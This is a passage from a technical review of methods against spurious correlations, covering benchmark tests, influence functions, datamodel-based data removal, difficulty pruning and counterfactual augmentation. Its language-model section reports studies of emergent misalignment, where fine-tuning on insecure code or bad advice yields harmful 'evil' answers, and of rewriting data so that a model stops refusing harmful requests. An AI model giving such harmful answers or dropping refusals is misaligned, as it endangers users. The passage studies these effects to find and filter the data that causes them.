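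The researchers propose three tests for a benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly. To measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they compare a model trained with group weights, M_RW, with one from standard training, M_ERM:

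$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{wg} \mid X_{wg},\, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{wg} \mid X_{wg},\, M_{ERM})}$$

The inputs X and labels Y come from the worst group in the test set. A high K means group weights make the correct labels much more probable, so the correlation causes much of the difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, the researchers made a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it had the same K as the original.

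ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three tests. MultiNLI failed the third, because its agreement with other benchmarks did not depend on how similar their K values were. This weakens the case for group DRO in the 2021 comparison, where its lead came entirely from MultiNLI. But K depends on the type of network, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing values for BERT and ResNet. CivilComments was the only other text benchmark, so there was little to compare MultiNLI with.

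A claim that one method is best therefore holds only for problems similar to the benchmark used to test it. Group weighting, resampling, group DRO and a form of classifier retraining were the most consistent across datasets. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets against always using group DRO, the method with the best average across all benchmarks. Their approach improved worst-group accuracy on six datasets by 0.2 to 2.2 points and lowered it on two by up to 3.6 points. Calculating K requires group labels, so developers looking for a method that works without them cannot use this approach.

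## Removing the training examples that drive the spurious behaviour

Balancing treats every example in a group alike. Group subsampling, for instance, discards landbirds on land at random, although some of these images may do much more than others to make the model rely on the background. Removing only the most harmful ones could fix the model and keep more of the data. To find them, a developer needs to estimate each training example's influence, which is how the model's behaviour would change if that example were removed or reweighted.

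### Influence functions and datamodels

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to train the model again without it, which for Waterbirds would take 4,795 extra training runs. Influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, start the derivation by giving example i a small extra weight ε in the training loss:

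$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell_i(\theta)\right]$$

Let f(θ) be any differentiable measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The influence of example i is the rate at which f changes with ε:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = \left.\frac{d f(\theta(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

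The last gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first gradient converts the resulting shift into a change in behaviour. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so its predicted effect is −I/n.

The Hessian takes the most computation. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 625 trillion for a network with 25 million parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces the matrix with much smaller ones, but they still have to compute a gradient for every training example.

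A datamodel predicts a model's output directly from the list of examples in its training set. For a test example z and a training subset D, a linear datamodel has the form

$$f\big(z;\theta(D)\big) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\, \tau(z)_i$$

where d_i is 1 if training example i belongs to D and 0 if it doesn't, θ(D) stands for the parameters after training on D, and f is log(p/(1−p)), with p the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Each coefficient τ(z)_i is the predicted contribution of training example i to performance on z, and a negative one means that the example hurts.

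Researchers first fitted these coefficients by training many models on random subsets and running a regression on the results. A cheaper estimator, TRAK, uses gradients. It compresses each gradient to a short vector g by random projection and calculates, up to a factor that depends on the model's confidence,

$$\tau(z)_i \;\propto\; g(z)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j g(z_j)\, g(z_j)^{\top}\Big)^{-1} g(z_i)$$

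This resembles the influence function, with a small matrix of projected gradients in place of the Hessian. It still takes a lot of compute, because the estimates are noisy and researchers average them over many models, typically 100, each trained on half of the data.

### Data Debiasing with Datamodels

*Better than Balancing* (2023) had already proposed removing the examples that attribution methods identify as driving a spurious correlation. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, turned datamodels into a full procedure. It requires group labels for the validation set but not for the training set:

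1. Train a model with standard training and measure its loss L_g on each group in the validation set.
2. Estimate the datamodel coefficients for every validation example, and average them within each group to get τ(g).
3. Give each training example i an alignment score, which weights the groups by how badly the model does on them:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\beta L_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} e^{\beta L_{g}}}$$

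4. Remove every training example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

The constant β controls how much the score concentrates on the worst group. With β = 0 all groups count equally, and with a very large β only the worst one counts. Jain and colleagues left it at 1, so two groups with losses of 1.5 and 0.2 would get 79% and 21% of the weight.

They tested the method on three standard benchmarks and on CelebA-Age, where the model classifies people as young or old. Gender is a proxy for age in this dataset because young women and old men are over-represented. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

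| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M with inferred groups | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
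| Group subsampling | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group upsampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

CelebA-Age has about 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples, so balancing by subsampling discards 30,000. D3M removed 2.4 times fewer examples and scored 7 points higher. Its rule of removing every example with a negative score removes slightly too many, since accuracy peaked with somewhat fewer removals. Group upsampling discards nothing and did just as well on this dataset, so D3M's clearest advantage is that it needs no group labels for the training set. The Waterbirds comparison is less reliable, because Just Train Twice scored 86.7% in its original paper and published scores for group DRO go up to 91.4%, far above the figures in this table.

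Jain and colleagues also examined which examples the method removed from CelebA-Age. The lowest scores clustered in recognizable subpopulations, such as "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these examples were mislabeled. Part of the gain may therefore come from cleaning up labels. Removing all of the five worst subpopulations raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, a smaller gain than from removing individually chosen examples.

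For developers with no group labels, a variant called Auto-D3M infers groups in the validation set. It assumes that the model's predictions on a minority group depend on different training examples from its other predictions. For each class, the developer finds the direction in which the validation examples' coefficient vectors τ(z) vary most (the first principal component) and splits the examples by their position along it. The threshold puts 35% of the class in the group with lower accuracy. The developer then applies D3M to the inferred groups.

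On ImageNet, which has no group labels, the first component separated photographs of tench (a fish) that included a person from those that did not, and cooked cauliflower from raw. Removing examples on this basis improved accuracy on the weaker group with little effect on ImageNet as a whole, though each class had only 50 test images. The method is not always automatic, because on MultiNLI the researchers inspected the components and picked the one that captured negation. That result therefore relied on knowing the proxy.

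### Pruning by difficulty

Datamodels need many trained models, but a single early checkpoint is enough to measure how hard each example is to learn. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) investigated whether hard examples contribute more to a spurious correlation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored each image by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training. They then drew a line through each of 100 images from one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network.

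When the line was on the 100 easiest training images, the network almost never misclassified test images of another class that had the line added. When it was on the 100 hardest, the network misclassified nearly all of them as the class with the line. This is probably because an easy image already has a low loss without the line, so using the line reduces the loss very little. With the easy images, the network learned the line in the early epochs but later stopped relying on it.

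The same pattern appeared in a gender classifier trained on CelebA portraits in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Excluding the hardest 10% of the men with glasses substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses, while excluding the easiest 97% did not help.

If the proxy is weak, a developer can use this result without knowing which examples contain it. These examples are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so pruning the hardest examples in each class removes the harmful ones along with others. With a strong proxy such as the Waterbirds background, the hardest examples are mostly the exceptions, and pruning them would delete the waterbirds on land that Just Train Twice repeats. For such data, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to prune the hardest examples only within the groups where the proxy matches the class. They reached 90.9% on Waterbirds, where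 they also balanced the classes, and 75.9% on MultiNLI. A developer who doesn't know the proxy may not know whether it is weak or strong, and choosing the wrong pruning method would make the problem worse. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found that existing pruning algorithms, designed to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, explain why one difficulty score is not enough. In a simplified model of a wide network, let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features and α the share of examples in the majority groups. If

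$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then early in training the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, for every majority example and above it for every minority example, however easy the core feature is. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background has to be only about 11% stronger than the bird for this to happen. The difficulty score then mostly measures whether the background matches.

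Their method therefore computes two scores. It first trains a deliberately biased network, giving each example the weight exp(−ℓ_i/median ℓ) so that the examples with the lowest loss count most. It then freezes this network and trains a second one with the loss

$$\ell\big(y,\; f_c(x) + \log f_s(x)\big)$$

where f_s is the biased network's output and f_c the second network's. Since f_s already accounts for what the background can predict, f_c has to learn the rest. An example's average loss over training in the first network measures the difficulty of its spurious feature, and in the second that of its core feature. These averages are a cheap stand-in for a memorization score, which measures how far a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it.

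The method keeps the examples that are hard for the biased network and fills the rest of the subset from the other examples. For a large subset, it takes those with the easiest core features, and for a small one it samples across the range of difficulty. With 10% of the data and no group labels, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on coloured digits, compared with 81.2% and 56.6% for class-balanced training on all the data.

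Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balancing the groups. A tenth of the training set is about 480 images, enough for all 240 exceptions and as many ordinary images. A model trained on a random group-balanced subset of that size scored 92.7%. On coloured digits the same baseline reached only 71.7%, but its results varied by almost 14 points between runs. The scores for the core feature may therefore help, but it is unclear how much.

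### Attribution in language models

Language models rarely have groups to balance, but influence functions can target any differentiable measure of behaviour. Much of the recent work is on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona the model learned in earlier training. The persona would then act as a proxy, since it fits the narrow data but also affects answers elsewhere.

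Influence functions usually start from one response, and the examples they rank highest often share its wording rather than its character. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the response with a direction v in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil". If a(x) is the activation vector for input x, the behaviour to explain is the dot product v·a(x), and the score becomes

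$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

For a violent answer to a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and slavery.

Kowal and colleagues also tested two faster scores. Projection difference measures how much further the training response lies along v than the response the model would have written. Vector filter uses only the training response's position along v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with vector filter. The Concept Influence time doesn't include estimating the inverse Hessian.

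The experiments used four datasets (misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems), each mixed half and half with harmless examples. The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the data, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned again. Another language model rated the results for evil and sycophancy. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait scores in every setting, and Concept Influence worked best. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. The scores that took less compute often did well but were unreliable on the maths data, whose errors have little obvious connection with evil.

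The methods ranked differently on real data. OpenAssistant is a collection of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The simplest method gave the best result, perhaps because toxic conversations are easy to recognize from their content.

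In those mixtures a filter could succeed just by separating bad examples from good ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed this possibility by training on 5,900 examples of career advice that were all bad. The resulting model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers to about 45% of unrelated test questions. The researchers then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and trained 12 models for each:

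| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The whole ranking was informative. When the researchers divided the data into tenths and trained on each separately, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. Some of this difference reflects how well the model learned the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also cut the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

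However, removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment by only 5 points, because the remaining examples were still harmful. The influence scores also transferred poorly between models. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but for different models the correlation was 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice and sometimes negative on career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data worked less well with another model's scores than with its own. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by score.

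### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues tested whether rewriting influential examples is more useful than deleting them. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters by influence on 300 such cases, and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones that either abstained or answered. All runs used the same data order, so shuffling could not cause the differences between them.

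According to the formula, deleting the examples with the most negative scores or doubling the weight of those with the most positive scores should make abstention more common. In practice, the effects were small and inconsistent, and some changes made abstention less common. Other weights didn't produce a steady trend either. Rewriting examples could make abstention more or less common, and usually had a much larger effect when the examples were influential than when they were chosen at random.

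A second experiment used HarmBench to test whether the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Its safety score was initially 0.841. Rewriting the most positive examples to encourage refusal raised the score to 0.859, and deleting them lowered it to 0.825. Rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten the same way. On XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the examples were rewritten to encourage refusal. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal, but that does not obviously explain why rewriting for compliance also gave 0.252.

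Influence scores can thus identify examples that matter to a behaviour without accurately predicting the effect of removing them. The formula describes an infinitesimal change in an example's weight at a minimum of the loss, but deletion is a finite change, and fine-tuning often stops before reaching a minimum. The formula also scores examples one at a time. If thousands of examples reinforce the same behaviour, removing a few hundred may leave it intact, whereas training on new responses pushes the model towards a different behaviour.

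Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), found the same problem with broad habits that appear when a base model becomes an assistant, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods ranked highest generally worked no better than removing random ones. Refusal was the main exception. Training only on coding problems also produced many of the habits, and stripping all bold type from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used it. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant persona from earlier training, in which case no small set of examples is responsible.

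### Online reinforcement learning

Attribution is even harder when the policy generates its own training data, as in online reinforcement learning. Deleting one response changes the policy and therefore the responses it produces later, so the rest of the data does not stay the same as it would in a fixed dataset.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first learned from ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". It then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each relative to the others. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus. An attribution method should therefore identify the responses that received the bonus.

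These responses did have a causal effect. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without them reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. The attribution methods appeared to find them with a precision of about 0.4, against a chance level of 0.09, but ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well.

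The reason is that a prompt contributes nothing to a GRPO update if all its responses earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward and hence larger gradients, so both rankings mainly identified the steps in which the model had learned something. Among those steps, every method performed at about chance level.

Scoring responses individually did not solve the problem. By the time of the test, the model used "QZXBT" in 82–93% of its responses, so any measure of fluency could identify most of those responses. After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal found that the gradient's direction ranked a response with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50%. When the second model's responses were sampled again, its figure fell from 62% to 53%, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

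In all three runs, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real responses containing the word. The gradient from a whole response mostly reflected its other tokens, so attribution to short spans may work better than attribution to whole responses. The evidence comes from one small model and one artificial word, and a habit such as sycophancy has no single token to trace.

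## Counterfactual examples for text and image classifiers

Counterfactual examples, which change one factor of a real example, can supply exceptions that a training set lacks.

### Two kinds of edit

One kind of edit changes the intended feature, so the label changes too. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected such edits for film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). A negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The words "sports movie" now appear once with each label, so they can't help a model tell the two reviews apart. Training on the pair teaches the model which words matter without anyone having to list the irrelevant ones.

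The other kind of edit changes the proxy and keeps the label. In an example that Kaushik and colleagues take from earlier work on gender bias, the edit replaces "he" with "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late". Training on both sentences teaches the model that its answer should not depend on gender. This works only for the proxy that the editor changed, so the developer must identify that proxy first. Preference pairs for reward models and paired prompts for language models can use the same idea.

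Adding a perfectly edited copy of every training example removes the correlation, whether the edit changes the spurious feature or the class. Suppose a developer copies every image in the Waterbirds training set and moves the bird in each copy to the opposite background. Each background then has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. If the developer instead keeps the background in each copy and replaces the bird with one of the other class, there are 3,554 birds of each class on land and 1,241 of each on water. In both cases, the class proportions are the same on both backgrounds, so the background contains no information about the class.

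### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by hand

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit about 2,500 film reviews from IMDb so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT.

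| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Editors left these words in place when they reversed each review's sentiment, so in the revised reviews "horror" is associated with good reviews and "romantic" with bad ones. A classifier trained on either set therefore does badly on the other. In the combined data, these words no longer predict the label. Training BERT on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews also raised its accuracy on new subjects, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to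 82.9% on Twitter posts.

The researchers also edited pairs from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. A model given only the second sentence of each pair scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on an equally large set that included edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%. BERT's accuracy on pairs with a rewritten first sentence rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

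Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a linear model of why this works. A causal feature x₁ determines the label, and a second feature x₂ merely shares a common cause with x₁. If the model can measure x₁ exactly, it gives x₂ no weight. If its measurement has noise of variance s, and every other variance and coefficient is 1, their formulas reduce to

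$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With s = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The researchers compare this noise to the imperfect features that a deep network learns from limited data. Editing x₁ directly breaks its link with x₂, so the weight on x₂ becomes zero no matter how noisy the measurement is.

They tested the idea by replacing words with random ones. When they replaced the words that people had marked as evidence for the label, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on IMDb film reviews and 29 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the other words, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp, so those words apparently helped only on IMDb.

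### When edited data did not help

Counterfactual edits improved sentiment classifiers on new subjects, but *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports no such gain for sentence pairs. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, was trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources. It did no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It did do better than when trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but if writing a new pair takes as long as editing one, editing has no advantage.

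Minimal edits also repeat most of the text, so the edited dataset contained fewer distinct four-word sequences than the ordinary data (42,500 compared with 60,200). On one test, RoBERTa did worse after training on the edited data than after training on just the 1,700 original pairs. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning.

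Counterexamples may also teach a model to drop a proxy without teaching it what to use instead. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* with a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a pattern, such as two identical neighbours. The number 2 was an easy proxy in the first 200,000 training sequences because it appeared exactly when the pattern did. The researchers then added up to 100,000 sequences with a 2 but no pattern, and up to 100,000 with the pattern but no 2.

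Across 1,191 trained models, adding sequences with a 2 but no pattern improved accuracy on such sequences. On average, it had no detectable effect on sequences with the pattern but no 2. Small additions, up to about 1% of the data, often improved accuracy in one case and lowered it in another, as if the network had swapped one rule about the 2 for another. With the hardest pattern, the network could stop relying on the 2 and still fail to use the pattern properly. It learned the pattern only when the data included many examples of the pattern without the 2.

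Such examples can be hard to get in real data. A template can easily produce two sentences that share most of their words but don't follow from each other, but it probably takes a human writer to produce entailments that share almost no words. However, Jha and colleagues' network was not pretrained, and a pretrained model may already have the features that theirs had to learn from scratch.

### Learning one robust feature at the expense of others

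A sentence pair usually has several features that affect the label, and a minimal edit changes only one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". If all the edits change verbs, the model learns to look only at verbs and will miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

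Their toy model has a label y of +1 or −1, robust features x_r, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to it can change:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

Let μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. A linear model fitted by least squares to unlimited data uses both kinds of feature, with weights (μ_r, μ_s)/3. An ideal edit flips the label, shifts x_r by −2yμ_r (the difference between the class means), and leaves x_s unchanged. Training on the originals and edits together gives weights (μ_r/2, 0), so the model ignores the spurious features even though nobody had to identify them.

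Now suppose the editors change only some of the robust features, x_{r1}, and let m = ‖μ_{r1}‖² be their share of the robust signal. The remaining robust features now appear equally often with both labels, just like the spurious ones, and the model gives them no weight either. To measure the damage, take test data where x_s is unrelated to the label and compare the model's output with that of the ideal model. The mean squared difference is

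$$\text{without edits: } \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{with incomplete edits: } \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

The error rises from 0.17 to 0.30 if the edits cover a quarter of the signal, and falls to 0.03 if they cover nine tenths. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits do harm whenever m, the share of the signal covered, is below (1+√13)/6, or about 0.767. That threshold seems too high, because under their stated assumptions, which give the figures above, the errors with and without the edits are equal at m = 0.5. Under either threshold, edits that cover too little of the signal do harm.

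Joshi and He then sorted the human edits of SNLI by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on every type. The baseline was fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited pairs. Accuracy is in per cent, and bold marks tests on the type of edit used in training.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
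|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | **75.3** | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words gained 4.5 points on that type of edit but lost almost 5 on average across the other five types. Training on insertions lost 14 points on negation. Phrase replacement is a broader category that overlaps with others, and training on it transferred better.

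The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples were edits, so the ordinary examples may have kept the other features useful.

The variety of edits seems to matter more than the number of edited examples. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 pairs. When they instead added more data with the same mix of edits, the edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Stronger pretraining removed the advantage. BERT scored 60.2% with the full edited set and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited set and 73.8% with ordinary data.

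The editors' habits also explain Huang and colleagues' result on negation. Editors often produced a contradiction by inserting a negation, which strengthened the correlation between negation and contradiction that the edits were meant to weaken. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

### Generated text

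Automatic edits can be cheaper and more varied than human edits, but the early ones were poor. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used style-transfer programs to reverse the sentiment of reviews, and BERT trained with these edits did 4.9 to 21.5 points worse on Amazon reviews than BERT trained with human edits.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model rewrite everything in a review except its main concepts, such as "film" and "source material", instead of making minimal edits. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on positive or only on negative text, and forced its output to include those concepts. With 2,203 generated examples per method, their approach gave 91.9% accuracy on Amazon reviews, the same as human edits. Two automatic methods that made minimal edits reached 90.0% and 91.0%, and training without edits reached 90.4%. On Twitter,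 human edits gave higher accuracy than their approach (80.3% against 78.7%).

The rewritten reviews still had to resemble the originals, and removing the required concepts lowered accuracy on almost every test. Adding more generated text doesn't always improve accuracy. In *CREST* (2023), adding generated reviews equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every new domain, but accuracy on new domains began to fall when the proportion reached 85%. It rose again when the whole training set had counterfactuals.

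Large language models can make edits that target particular proxies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most strongly linked to one label. A language model then rewrites the first sentence of pairs that contain such a phrase so that a different label applies, and several other models check the result. As a result, the phrase appears with conflicting labels. To address several biases together, *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into subject–relation–object triples, changes these and has a language model write a new text from them. The paper cautions that data generated for one classifier may not help another.

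### Generated images

Image generators make it practical to change the proxy and keep the label. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. An object detector and a segmentation model locate the bird and trace its outline.
2. An image generator repaints everything outside the outline four times, for Waterbirds as an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest.
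3. The program pastes the original bird back in and discards any image in which the detector can no longer find it.
4. The developer trains the network to represent different versions of the same bird alike, then fine-tunes it with group DRO.

If z_u and z_v are the network's representations of two versions of one bird, step 4 first minimizes

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_v)/\tau)}{\sum_{n\neq u}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_n)/\tau)}$$

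where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The background differs between the two versions, so the network can lower this loss by representing the bird.

The method's worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on NICO++, just above the 92.4% and 87.3% of the best earlier methods in the comparison. The lead was larger on MetaShift, at 81.7% against 78.3%. MetaShift's training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and its test images show both on shelves. Without the step that aligns different versions, the Waterbirds score fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% that the paper lists for group DRO without generated images. So on Waterbirds, the generated images do not seem to have helped simply as extra training data. The method also needs group labels for training and validation.

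*SAGE* needs no group labels. It generates new images instead of editing individual photographs, so they are not strictly counterfactual examples, but they fill the same gaps in the data. It first clusters the images of each class by visual similarity, and the clusters often match the proxy. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of the images have the most common background of their cluster. It then fine-tunes the generator Stable Diffusion to produce images of each cluster, and makes as many new images as the training set contains, favouring the rare clusters. Finally, it retrains the last layer on a second generated set that is balanced across clusters. The table shows what each part adds to worst-group accuracy.

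| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| With generic generated images added | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| With SAGE images added | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Last layer retrained on generated images | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Full method | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Generic images of each class helped little or not at all, so the benefit depends on which images the generator makes. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the gain came from retraining the last layer on balanced data. The full method beat the best earlier methods without group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. Fine-tuning the generator took about 16 GPU-hours for Waterbirds and 128 for CelebA.

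Success also depends on how well the generator models the subject. On photographs of skin lesions, SAGE scored 57.8% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, though the next-best method in the comparison reached only 55.1%.

### Faults in the edits

Edits can leave traces that a model can detect. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. A model that can do this might keep using the spurious correlation for the originals, learn the opposite correlation for the edits, and then apply the original one to new data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton raised this concern themselves, and their results on Amazon and Twitter suggest that it was not the main effect there. Image classifiers could have the same problem. For MetaShift, Yadav and colleagues repainted images only with the background typical of the other class, so a network that can recognize repainted images could learn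 the reversed link between background and class for those images alone.

An edit may also change more than intended. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes fast portrait-editing methods that change hair colour and gender together because the two are correlated in the data. If such a method turned a dark-haired man into a blond woman, it would add to a group that is already common in CelebA, and blond men would remain rare.

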